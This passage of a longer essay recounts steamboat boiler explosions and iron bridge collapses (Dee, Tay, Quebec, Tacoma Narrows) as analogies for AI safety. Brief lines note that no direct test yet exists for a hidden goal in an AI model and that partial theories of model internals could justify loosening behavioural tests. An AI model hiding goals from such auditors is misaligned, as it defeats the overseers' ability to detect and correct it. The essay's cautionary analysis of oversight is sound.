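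An auditor whose probe has worked on every model so far may be relying on similar luck. Tests on small models are valid for large ones only if whatever makes the probe work stays the same as models grow, and nobody has yet found an explanation for probes like Heyman's for masonry.

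## Steam boilers: how explosions fell before and after the science

People who defend practice without theory cite the steam engine more than any other machine. The iron in a nineteenth-century steamboat boiler often bore a third or more of the load that would break it, while the piers of a cathedral carry less than a tenth of the load that would crush them. A boiler that failed could kill everyone nearby. The steam engine's safety record is unusually easy to check, because economists have estimated both how often steamboat boilers exploded and how far people travelled on the boats.

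### The theory that engineers lacked

Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which mainly explains how much work an engine can get out of heat. A boiler bursts when the steam inside it pulls the metal apart, and much simpler mechanics can describe that. But early engineers couldn't explain why a boiler that had held for months suddenly gave way. The accident researcher Nancy Leveson says in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but understood little about how pressure built up in a boiler, what corrosion did to it, or what made it explode.

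James Watt had avoided the problem by using steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he campaigned against higher pressures as too dangerous. His patent expired in 1800, and other inventors soon built high-pressure engines. These suited the Mississippi and its tributaries, where boats needed engines light enough for shallow water and powerful enough for strong currents. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the boiler that became typical there as a cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, riveted together from quarter-inch wrought-iron plate.

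To find the stress in the wall, imagine cutting a length $L$ of the cylinder in half along its axis. Steam at pressure $p$ pushes the halves apart with a force of $p \times 2rL$, where $r$ is the radius. Two strips of metal, each of thickness $t$ and length $L$, hold the halves together. If the stress in the metal is $\sigma$, the forces balance when $\sigma \times 2tL = p \times 2rL$, so at 100 psi

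$$\sigma = \frac{pr}{t} = \frac{100 \times 21}{0.25} = 8{,}400 \text{ psi}$$

Good wrought-iron plate breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, which gives a factor of safety of about 6. But the boiler would break first at a seam, where a row of rivet holes weakens the plate. The seam might keep 56 percent of the plate's strength, and rust might later remove a sixteenth of an inch of metal. Iron also weakens when it overheats. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) reports that crews in the 1850s usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi.

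| Condition of the boiler | Strength (psi) | Stress (psi) | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plate at 100 psi | 50,000 | 8,400 | 6.0 |
| The same, at a riveted seam | 28,000 | 8,400 | 3.3 |
| After rust removes 1/16 inch | 28,000 | 11,200 | 2.5 |
| At 200 psi | 28,000 | 22,400 | 1.25 |
| After heat removes a third of the strength | 18,700 | 22,400 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the boiler bursts. The calculation doesn't require thermodynamics, and some people at the time understood the main idea. William Redfield, an agent for a steam navigation company, argued for stronger boilers and qualified engineers instead of a search for one special cause. But in 1830 the steamboat captain T. J. Haldeman complained that barely one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve.

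The formula also doesn't cover the collapse of the flues, two large pipes that carried hot gas from the fire through the water in each boiler. Steam pressed on them from outside, so they could crumple at a pressure that the outer wall could withstand. An engineer who calculated only the stress in the outer wall would have had no factor of safety against such a collapse. Bernhardt says these collapses were very common and often drenched the crew in scalding water.

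### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* puts the initial budget at about $1,500 and calls it the first federal money for private research. Three years earlier the institute had offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody had won it.

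Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy, led the work between 1831 and 1836. His team built a glass boiler, 14 inches long, to watch the water and compare its true level with the level the gauge showed. They also built a three-foot iron boiler inside a brick furnace. For the most violent tests, they took boilers to an abandoned quarry and blew them up.

The team found that hot iron did not split water into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. This contradicted a popular theory that hydrogen produced this way caused the explosions. Witnesses had reported a blue flame, which seemed to support the theory.

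Another theory blamed cold water. People thought that if the water level fell and the metal became very hot, fresh water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The experiments showed that adding water actually lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. Anyone who believed the old theory had a reason not to refill a boiler that was running dry.

Many rivermen also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In the quarry, the team raised the pressure slowly and the boiler exploded anyway. This made explosions less mysterious, since slowly rising pressure could simply exceed a boiler's strength.

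A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, used a testing machine he had designed to measure the strength of iron and copper at different temperatures. Their results provided the strength figures needed for a calculation like the one above. The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837.

The experiments were science, so the later fall in explosions wasn't purely a case of practice without science. But the experiments didn't require a correct theory of heat. According to Bernhardt, Bache used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of substance and which physicists later abandoned. He could still rule out false causes of explosions by building a boiler and testing them in it.

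### How slowly the findings travelled

The institute printed only 500 copies of its report on explosions, though it also published the report in instalments in its journal. Langlois and colleagues find that confusion about the causes continued for years. In 1849, 13 years after the original report, the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new study that included long extracts from it.

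Even then, some engineers weren't interested. Haldeman was on a boat nearby when the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850. He wrote that a boy had offered a pamphlet about explosions that same day to the *Knoxville*'s engineer, who refused it because he understood his business.

Practical people made progress without the report. They knew from experience that explosions often followed low water, although they couldn't explain why. The best example of a remedy that worked without an explanation is probably the "doctor," a separately powered water pump that many owners installed in the years before 1852. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The main engine drove the usual water pump, so when a boat stopped, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept boiling away water that was often only an inch deep above the flues. The doctor could supply water while the boat was standing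 still.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress did not regulate boilers until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. The law it passed that year required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, which was his only income from the job. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

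The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court. That could have been a powerful incentive to prevent explosions, but few people sued, partly because many owners couldn't afford damages.

The 1852 Act created a federal inspection service and required a yearly proof test. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped it to one and a half times its working pressure. Since water hardly compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits in this test but doesn't explode. The Act also required a locked safety valve, an adequate water supply and iron plate stamped with its quality, and it allowed inspectors to license engineers.

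The proof test showed whether a boiler was strong enough that day, whatever the cause of any weakness. It was less informative about the rest of the year, because a boiler that only just passed would burst at its working pressure if it lost a third of its strength before the next test. Inspectors also tested boilers cold, so the test did not show what would happen if the iron overheated.

Crews could undo the protection by exceeding the working pressure. Langlois and colleagues give the Act's limit as 110 psi, though Bernhardt gives 150. If the limit was 110 psi, no test would have gone above 165 psi, which is less than the pressure many crews used.

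### What the numbers show

Langlois and colleagues estimate traffic in person-miles, where one person-mile is one person travelling one mile. There were about 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825, 0.008 in 1852, and 0.002 in both 1853 and 1860. The rate fell by about nine tenths before the second Act took effect, and then by almost three quarters in a single year.

Single years can mislead because the counts are small. The year 1825 had only four explosions, and 1830 was the worst year in the series. Multiplying the yearly rates by the traffic gives the number of explosions, and grouping the years makes the pattern clearer.

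| Years | Explosions | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 449 | 0.038 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 1,987 | 0.023 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 3,882 | 0.010 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 8,493 | 0.008 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 12,480 | 0.002 |

At the 1848–52 rate, there would have been about 101 explosions in the next five years. There were 29, a difference too large to be due to chance.

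The table also helps with a dispute between historians. In 1966 John Burke described a failing, unregulated industry that Congress gradually brought under control. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel had been getting safer long before effective regulation, and that the risk per mile of dying in an explosion was comparable to that of car travel for much of the twentieth century. They are right about the risk to each traveller, but traffic grew so fast that the number of explosions still rose, from 17 in the first five years of the series to 69 in the last five before the Act took effect, and deaths rose from 88 to about 900. A contemporary was therefore also right when he wrote to Scientific American that disasters had been constantly increasing before the 1852 law.

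To separate the causes, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of the yearly rate. It includes the passage of time, the age of the fleet, the number of people on each boat, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1853. The coefficient on that last variable is −1.049, and

$$e^{-1.049} \approx 0.35$$

so the explosion rate after the Act was about 65 percent lower than the other factors predict. A similar variable for the 1838 Act had no significant effect. The economists also moved the switch to other years as a check. When they put it in 1848 or 1850 it had no significant effect, which suggests that something did change at about the time of the second Act.

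They attribute the rest of the fall to gradual improvements in machinery and in how owners ran their boats. In their equation, explosions fall by about 16 percent a year with everything else held constant. Their yearly projections of explosions without the Act add up to about 131 between 1853 and 1860, compared with 47 in reality, and the gap narrows towards 1860.

That projection may overstate how much the industry would have improved without regulation. The explosion rate in 1850–52 was only about 8 percent lower than in 1839–41. Larger and more crowded boats may have masked some progress, as the equation assumes. But if progress had really stalled, the Act had a larger effect than the projection implies.

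The equation has no variable for research. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation, but they didn't test it. The 10,000 copies of 1849 came out only a few years before the sharp fall, and doctor pumps and better water gauges spread in the same few years. Any of these could account for some of what the equation attributes to the Act. The equation also can't show which part of the Act worked, although the economists give special credit to the proof test.

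Other evidence is mixed. According to Bernhardt, David Denault, who assembled the data, had concluded in his thesis a year earlier that nobody could show that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries. He gave more credit to knowledge about the strength of boilers. Contemporaries also disagreed. Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* printed a claim, by a writer who had helped to get the law passed, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months. The magazine's *Steamboat Accidents* reported a great number of accidents since the law took effect. Both could be true, because boats also sank, burned and collided. In an inspector's figures for 1860, published in Scientific American, explosions caused only 80 of 474 steamboat deaths.

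The 1852 Act probably prevented many explosions, but boilers had become much safer before it passed. We can't tell from the data how much of either improvement came from the Franklin Institute's research.

### The Evans safety guard

One safety device did come directly from that research, but it worked poorly. French law required boilers to have a plug of fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen temperature to warn of overheating. Bache's team found that steam pressure squeezed the more easily melted metals out of the plug, so the remaining alloy melted at the wrong temperature. To fix this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube, where heat could reach it but steam could not press on it.

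The inventor Cadwallader Evans spent nearly two decades turning this idea into an automatic alarm, which he completed in 1850. Haldeman trusted the Evans safety guard enough to offer to stand over boilers fitted with one and defy anyone to blow them up. The 1852 Act didn't name the device, but one of its technical provisions gave the Treasury Department grounds to promote the guard, and by 1855 the department had put it on hundreds of boats.

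Engineers on the boats called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". The Treasury paid for new research on the alloy, and in 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for tampering with a guard. By the early 1860s its own inspectors had quietly given up the device.

Bernhardt says the guard apparently did not work well, but his main explanation is a conflict over who counted as an expert. Engineers disliked a machine that took control from them, and they sometimes had good reason to exceed the usual pressure. A boat without enough power in a strong current could hit rocks or another vessel, and many passengers had drowned that way.

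Small errors in an alloy's melting point also mattered. In a boiler with enough water, steam is about 338°F at 100 psi and about 366°F at 150 psi. An alloy meant to melt at 100 psi would therefore give no alarm until 150 psi if its melting point was 28 degrees too high. If its melting point was too low, it would stop a boat whose boiler was safe. Even a perfect alloy would have given no warning of a rusty seam that was about to break at a normal temperature.

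Good laboratory work led to a device that solved part of the problem but failed in use. The doctor pump had less science behind it and fitted the way crews already worked. We can't tell whether removing the guards did any harm, because the explosion data end in 1860, just as the inspectors were giving them up.

### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 Act covered steamboats, but most boilers were in factories, mills and locomotives. Private insurers did much of the early safety work there. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has a reason to inspect the boiler first and to refuse to insure an unsafe one. Design World dates the founding of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded.

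Private inspection did not quickly solve the problem. Hartford's records show about one boiler explosion a day in the United States in 1897. Many more boilers were in use by then, so individual boilers may not have become more dangerous. But insurers could inspect only the boilers whose owners bought insurance.

Leveson, comparing steam engines with software in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference. By then engineers in both countries could read the same science, so the gap must have come mostly from how people built, inspected and ran their boilers.

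Leveson attributes the fall in explosions to the strict standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century. These standards did not include regular state inspection of factory boilers, at least at first. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) quotes evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1870 that boilers under factories were not inspected at all, even though poorly trained workers often ran them.

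In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed a uniform boiler code in 1914 and published it in 1915. It set a factor of safety of 5 and applied it to the strength of the seam, where a boiler was most likely to break. For the steamboat boiler in the earlier example, whose seam breaks at 28,000 psi, the highest permitted pressure would be

$$p = \frac{28{,}000}{5} \times \frac{0.25}{21} \approx 67 \text{ psi}$$

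or about a third of what some crews had used. The society reduced the factor to 4 around the middle of the twentieth century and to 3.5 in 1999. Steel had become more uniform, and engineers could inspect welds and calculate stresses more accurately, so they needed less spare metal to cover what they didn't know.

Besides the factor of 5, the code has a rule for older boilers whose plates overlap at the seam. The overlap keeps the wall from being a perfect circle, so the wall bends a little whenever the pressure changes, and cracks can grow slowly at the seam where inspectors can't see them. The formula for wall stress assumes a perfect circle, so it doesn't account for this bending. The museum curator John Bowditch explains that the code therefore bars these boilers from high-pressure use once they are more than 20 years old, however strong they seem. Engineers took a similar approach to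 rust. Farm Collector recounts that one engineering handbook from around 1900 advised builders to add extra metal wherever a part was likely to corrode.

Boiler explosions became rare in industrial countries during the twentieth century. The code surely helped, but it is hard to say how much, because automatic controls and better steel arrived in the same decades and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

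### Leveson's warning

Leveson concludes from the history of boilers that when a technology has got ahead of its science and engineering, the result "has always been increased risk and accidents" until they caught up. In her view, early safety valves and fusible plugs failed to stop the explosions because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler.

Her article applies this to software that controls dangerous machines. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety checks that earlier machines had made with separate hardware. It gave massive overdoses in seven accidents between 1985 and 1987, after which the company put hardware safeguards back. Another example is having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. This protects people only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments cast doubt on whether they do.

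She advises keeping dangerous systems simple and keeping independent safeguards while researchers test whether their methods work. She doesn't conclude that people must wait for a complete theory. She contrasts a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could check by formal methods, with a British one of 100,000 lines that was too complex for those methods.

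The steamboat data support her point about the harm. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate that explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Some of them would have survived if crews had been given better knowledge of low water and weak iron sooner.

The data fit less well with the idea that safety had to wait for the science. Leveson says that engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after mid-century, and that effective procedures came only then. On the western rivers, explosions per person-mile had already fallen by about nine tenths by 1852, and the remaining rate fell by almost three quarters in 1853, the first year of the new inspections. Her general claim is also hard to test, because any improvement that came without new science could count as engineering catching up.

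Her figures for 1905 are in some ways better evidence against relying on science alone. American engineers had known for decades why boilers burst, but hundreds of people a year still died because many owners were free to ignore that knowledge. Where inspectors had authority, they could test a boiler by pumping it beyond its working pressure to see whether it held. Nobody has devised an equally direct test for a hidden goal in an AI model.

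## Iron and steel bridges: failures the safety factor did not cover

A railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, England, passed a test much like those used on boilers. Velez (2013) reports in *Design Complacency* that before the bridge opened in 1846, three linked trains crossed it, weighing about 90 tons in total, far more than the normal traffic. About six months after opening, it broke under an ordinary passenger train. Bridge engineers had rules, safety factors and a growing body of theory, but over the next century they lost several major bridges to failures their calculations didn't cover.

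### The Dee bridge, 1847

Cast iron resists squeezing much better than stretching. A load on a beam squeezes the top and stretches the bottom, so engineers gave cast-iron girders a much larger flange (the strip that sticks out along an edge) at the bottom than at the top, in a ratio of 16 to 3 according to UNC Charlotte. Foundries couldn't cast a sound girder longer than about 35 feet. For longer spans, engineers bolted several castings end to end and added tie rods of wrought iron, which resists stretching much better.

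The first of these trussed girders, built in about 1839, spanned 60 feet, and engineers built dozens more over the next few years. Robert Stephenson, a leading railway engineer of the time, gave the Dee bridge three spans of 98 feet. Velez says they were nearly 10 feet longer than any before them, and that Stephenson calculated their strength from an equation fitted to tests on much shorter girders. The government inspector disliked the design. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski quotes a colleague's view that the inspector virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many others like it seemed to work.

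The first warning came before the bridge opened, when a girder cracked. Stephenson blamed a casting fault and had the section replaced. Later, painters working underneath measured the girders sinking three to five inches under passenger trains. On 24 May 1847, workers spread about 18 tons of broken stone on the deck to protect its timbers from sparks. A girder broke under the next train, and five people died.

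Stephenson blamed the failure on a derailed wagon striking the girder. Two government-appointed investigators, James Walker and Captain Simmons, disagreed. According to William Pole's summary of their report in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, they found the bridge strong enough if the cast iron and the rods shared the load equally, but neither was strong enough alone, and it was very hard to make them share it.

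Suppose the girder could carry 60 tons and the rods another 60. If they shared the load equally, they could carry 120 tons together. But if the girder was stiffer and took 80 percent of the load, it would break at a total of 75 tons, because 80 percent of 75 is 60. Stephenson later advised engineers to avoid all designs that combine two independent systems. The same problem can arise with any two safeguards if their builder simply adds their strengths.

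Experts still disagree about how the girder failed. Pole thought the rods pulled the girder's ends inwards and crushed the small top flange. Many modern engineers think the flange buckled sideways and the girder twisted. Another team blames a fatigue crack, one that grows a little with each passing load, at the corner of a decorative moulding. In the first two explanations, the top flange was the weak part. Engineers had kept it small because they were worried about the bottom flange, and the rods, which Stephenson had added for safety, compressed it further.

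### The Royal Commission's factor of six

Without help from the rods, the Dee girders had a safety factor of only about 1.5. After the accident, the government appointed a Royal Commission to study iron in railway bridges. The reason given in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, was that engineers had enough experience of cast iron under steady pressure, but not under heavy weights moving at high speed. The railways had used the old rules outside the conditions in which they were valid.

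The commission asked leading engineers what safety factor they used. Petroski reports in *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods* that their answers ranged from 3 to 7. For a girder that breaks under 210 tons, a factor of 3 limits the load to 70 tons and a factor of 7 limits it to 30. Stephenson's factor of 1.5 would have allowed 140 tons.

The commission chose a factor of 6, recommending that the greatest load never exceed one-sixth of the stationary weight that would break the beam if placed at its centre. This was a fairly strict way to define the breaking load, because a weight at the centre causes twice the maximum bending stress of the same weight spread evenly along the beam. For the girder above, the limit would be 35 tons.

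A factor of 6 might have saved the Dee bridge, even though the commission didn't base it on a theory of buckling. For girders with the same cross-section, the load that snaps one falls in proportion to its length, while the load that makes it buckle sideways falls with the square of its length. Suppose that buckling a 30-foot girder takes three times the load that would snap it, so that engineers who test short girders never see one buckle. At 98 feet, the ratio is

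$$\frac{\text{load that buckles it}}{\text{load that snaps it}} = 3 \times \frac{30}{98} \approx 0.92$$

and the girder buckles first. An engineer who used a factor of 6 against snapping would still have a factor of 5.5 against buckling, without ever having thought about it. With Stephenson's 1.5, the factor against buckling would be 1.4, which leaves little room for heavy ballast or badly adjusted rods.

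A generous safety margin can cover a failure mode that nobody has listed, which gives some support to the pragmatists. But it works only if the same kind of load causes both the listed and unlisted failures, and the unlisted one doesn't occur at a much smaller load.

The commission did not ask Parliament to make its safety factor a legal requirement. It agreed with Stephenson that legislation on the form of iron bridges would be unwise, and the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel also objected to fixed rules. The railways still acted quickly. Thorpe says in *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers* that they propped up similar bridges and later replaced them with stronger designs in wrought iron or steel. Stephenson turned to wrought-iron tubes for bridges including the Britannia Bridge in Wales. It had hardly any precedent, and he designed it much more cautiously.

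### The Tay bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's railway bridge over the Tay estuary in Scotland, completed in 1878, was the longest in the world, but none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to. Its riskier changes were in the piers. According to the Open University's *Pole and Stewart report*, Bouch replaced brick piers with cast-iron ones and used six columns in each instead of eight. Allan Stewart, the engineer who had apparently approved these changes, told the inquiry that he had done calculations at the time but couldn't produce them.

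In late December 1879, a storm blew the highest girders into the river with a train on them. The train carried 75 passengers, by Petroski's count, and nobody survived. The court of inquiry blamed "the insufficiency of the cross bracing and its fastenings", the parts meant to keep the piers from leaning over. The court's president called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

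Bouch had assumed that the strongest wind would push with barely a fifth of the force that may have struck the bridge that night. If the bracing had a safety factor of 4 against the wind he assumed, its factor against five times that force would be

$$\frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

and it would fail even in perfect condition. It may not have been in perfect condition. Researchers who enlarged photographs of the wreckage found many broken lugs, the cast-iron projections that held the bracing to the columns. They think that trains had been shaking a loose structure and cracking the lugs for some time. If the lugs had lost 40 percent of their strength, the factor would have been below 0.5.

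Engineers already knew that wind could blow a structure over. The Tay bridge probably fell because Bouch used the wrong load in his calculation and the builders made the bridge weaker than he expected. Inspectors can find bad castings and designers can measure the wind, so better practice could have prevented the disaster without new theory.

Engineers went on building bridges of this type but made them resist much stronger winds. The railway also took the planned Forth Bridge, near Edinburgh, away from Bouch. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker instead built a massive cantilever bridge, in which arms extend from the piers towards each other. Its main spans were twice as long as those of existing cantilevers, and it is still standing.

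### The Quebec bridge, 1907

The success of the Forth Bridge encouraged other engineers to copy it with less steel. Theodore Cooper designed a bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec with a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. It also looked much more slender. It collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

Most of the load on a very long bridge is the bridge's own weight. Petroski says the steel can make up over 80 percent of the total. The designer therefore has to guess the weight of the steel, calculate how much steel is needed to carry that weight and the traffic, and repeat the calculation with the new figure.

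Suppose that every 100 tons of load needs 80 tons of steel, and that the traffic weighs 20 tons. The right answer is 80 tons of steel, since the total load is then 100 tons. A designer who starts with a guess of 50 tons gets

$$0.8 \times (50+20) = 56, \qquad 0.8 \times (56+20) \approx 61, \qquad 0.8 \times (61+20) \approx 65$$

and is still 15 tons short after three rounds. Anyone who stops after the first round will build a bridge with 56 tons of steel. Its total load will be 76 tons instead of the 70 used in the calculation, an error of only 9 percent, although the bridge really needs 43 percent more steel. A small mismatch in the weight can therefore hide a much larger fault in the design.

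A royal commission found that Peter Szlapka, who did the detailed calculations, had stopped them too soon, so some of his estimates of strength were as much as 20 percent too high. That error alone would only have reduced a safety factor of 2 to about 1.7. The main compression members, the parts that the load squeezed, were also too slender, and they buckled.

A steel bar one inch square might break under a pull of 50,000 pounds, whatever its length. Under a push, it buckles at a load of

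$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the steel, $I$ measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and $L$ is the length. At 5 feet this is about 6,600 pounds, and at 10 feet about 1,700. If the bar has to carry 5,000 pounds, its safety factor is 10 against a pull. Against a push it is 1.3 at 5 feet and 0.33 at 10 feet. Stronger steel would not help, because the strength of the steel doesn't appear in the formula.

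Engineers had known this formula for well over a century, but it describes a solid, perfectly straight bar. The compression members at Quebec were large plates joined by thin bars, and engineers hadn't tested any like them at that size. In earlier cantilevers, the compression members were short and thick enough that buckling hardly mattered.

Petroski also blames the way Cooper ran the project. Cooper was in poor health, directed the work from New York and never visited the site. He didn't respond in time to signs that the steel was not carrying the load properly, and Szlapka had no field experience to help him interpret them. Engineers later redesigned the bridge and finished it in 1917. It still has the longest cantilever span in the world, partly because designers have since preferred suspension bridges for the greatest distances.

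### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables strung between towers. Wind had wrecked several early ones, and John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures before building his own. He stiffened his decks with deep trusses (frameworks of triangles) and added diagonal cables to limit movement.

This worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying. Brady explains in *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013) that by the 1900s aerodynamic failure seemed so remote that designers probably didn't consider it. They gradually left out the trusses and diagonal cables. Wind had destroyed the wooden deck of Telford's bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales several times, but engineers dismissed this because they believed wind could not do the same to heavy steel.

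The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had the third-longest suspended span in the world when it opened in 1940, at 2,800 feet. Its design was daring because the deck was so narrow and light. The span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which was already 3,500 feet long. Tacoma's deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. If the wind lifted each deck with a force of 1,000 pounds per foot, it would offset about 3 percent of the weight in New York and at least 17 percent at Tacoma.

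An engineer who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge design recommended making the bridge wider. Leon Moisseiff, then the leading designer of suspension bridges, refused, citing his experience and his theories about their behavior. Other slender bridges had already begun to move in the wind, and Brady says that the oscillations of the Thousand Islands Bridge were potentially destructive. The Tacoma deck fell in a 42-mile-per-hour wind within months of opening, but nobody died.

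Designers did calculate the effect of wind, but they assumed that it would only push the deck sideways. Suppose that the deck could withstand a steady sideways wind of 120 miles per hour. The pressure of wind grows with the square of its speed, so at 42 miles per hour the safety factor is

$$\left(\frac{120}{42}\right)^2 \approx 8.2$$

which is higher than the Royal Commission's 6.

But a deck can resist a sideways push well and still twist easily. Cutting a slit along the whole length of a square steel tube with 10-inch sides and walls a tenth of an inch thick hardly changes its resistance to bending, but reduces its resistance to twisting by a factor of about 7,500. Tacoma's deck was a roadway between two shallow girders, with no closed tube to stiffen it against twisting.

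Twisting is dangerous because it changes how the air flows around the deck, and that flow can push the deck further in the direction it is already moving. Below a certain wind speed, say 40 miles per hour, friction in the structure absorbs the extra energy and the motion dies out. Above that speed, each twist can be larger than the last, even if the wind blows no harder.

| Design | Safety factor against a sideways push | Critical speed ÷ actual wind speed |
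|---|---|---|
| Original deck | 8.2 | 0.95 |
| Twice as strong sideways | 16 | 0.95 |
| Four times as stiff against twisting | 8.2 | 1.9 |

Doubling the sideways strength does not change the ratio in the last column. Making the deck four times as stiff against twisting doubles its natural twisting frequency, and with it the critical wind speed.

Extra strength doesn't help much even against the twisting itself. If each cycle lasts five seconds and makes the twist 3 percent larger, a twist of one degree will reach 45 degrees after about 129 cycles, or 11 minutes. A deck that could survive twice as large a twist would last only another 23 cycles, or about two minutes. Real oscillations grow less regularly, but extra strength still gives little protection against any process whose growth causes further growth. Here, unlike at the Dee, the designers could learn almost nothing about the failure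 mode they had missed from the safety factor they calculated.

### A better theory and a weaker bridge

Moisseiff's work relied on the deflection theory, which was more accurate than the elastic theory that engineers had used before. When traffic loads one part of a suspension bridge, the deck bends and the cable changes shape. The elastic theory ignored the effect of that change on the forces. It gave the bending moment in the deck, which measures how strongly the load tries to bend it, as

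$$M = M_0 - hy$$

where $M_0$ is the moment if the deck had no help from the cable, $h$ is the extra horizontal pull that the traffic puts on the cable, and $y$ is how far the cable normally hangs down at that point. The deflection theory adds a term:

$$M = M_0 - hy - (H+h)v$$

Here $H$ is the pull that the bridge's own weight already puts on the cable, and $v$ is how far the deck sinks under traffic. As the deck sinks, the tight cable resists changing shape and carries some of the load.

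The new term can be large. Suppose the elastic theory gives a moment of 30,000 foot-tons, the total pull $H+h$ is 10,000 tons, and the deck sinks by 2 feet. The deflection theory subtracts 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 foot-tons, so the deck needs only a third of the strength the older calculation required. A more flexible deck also sinks further, so the cable carries more of the load. Engineers could therefore save a lot of steel by making decks shallower and more flexible, and could show by a sound calculation that the traffic would be safe.

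The calculation was right about traffic. But designers who used the elastic theory had been building decks stiffer than traffic required, and the extra stiffness also resisted wind. They hadn't added it for that reason, so when Moisseiff and others removed it, their calculations didn't show the loss of wind resistance. An incomplete theory can therefore remove a safety margin that a cruder rule had kept.

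Tacoma is an awkward case for people who want theory first, because its designers used a better theory than the earlier one and built a worse bridge. Those people can fairly reply that the theory's limit was visible in its equation, as it is in the pendulum formula, because the equation has no term for motion over time. But Moisseiff and most of his colleagues saw no reason to think that the limit mattered, and they couldn't have learned from the equation that it did.

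The Tacoma collapse doesn't support relying on practice alone either, because decades of success with ever lighter bridges had persuaded engineers to drop Roebling's precautions. The reviewer recommended staying close to the proportions of existing bridges. That rule would have saved the Tacoma bridge, but it would also have ruled out the Forth Bridge and the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the longest suspended span.

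Engineers responded by testing model decks in wind tunnels, which let them compare designs before they fully understood the airflow. They rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with stiffening trusses, an older practice, and later gave the Severn and Humber bridges in Britain decks shaped somewhat like wings.

AI developers could repeat Moisseiff's mistake if they used a partial theory of a model's internals to justify fewer behavioural tests or looser limits on what the model may do. The theory might be correct about the danger it describes, but the tests and limits might also have been protecting people from dangers the theory does not cover.

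### A disaster every thirty years?

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They singled out the four collapses above and a group of box-girder bridges, built from hollow steel boxes, that failed around 1970. Each bridge was of a type that was established at the time. As Brady quotes them, the accidents happened because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not because engineers had ignored the accepted rules. Something that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges of each type became critical as engineers built larger ones.

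Petroski has done most to spread this idea. He argues that when a design works, engineers have good reasons to use less material, lengthen the span and reduce the safety factor. Each success seems to justify the next step. Younger engineers inherit the method but may not know the assumptions behind it, so they do not notice when those assumptions no longer hold.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. They offered this only as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence, but suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

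If five dates fall at random, the chance that all four gaps are within 10 percent of their average is only 1 in 2,000, provided the five accidents were chosen before anyone looked at the dates. Any 14 accidents contain 2,002 sets of five, so a person free to choose among them should expect to find about one equally regular sequence by luck. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents. Their choice was limited to prominent failures of established designs, but deciding which failures to count still involves judgement.

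*Bridge Disasters in America*, an 1887 pamphlet, says that at least 40 bridges fell every year in the United States. It blames nearly all such disasters on defects that efficient inspection would easily have found. Most failures may therefore have had little to do with new behaviour or forgotten theory.

The pattern has also been a poor basis for forecasting. In the 1990s Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to its towers, would fail around 2000, but none did. Cables on such bridges had begun to shake in the wind, and engineers fitted dampers to control them, so perhaps people paid more attention to the warnings this time. If so, the theory is hard to test, because heeding the warnings prevents the failures it predicts.

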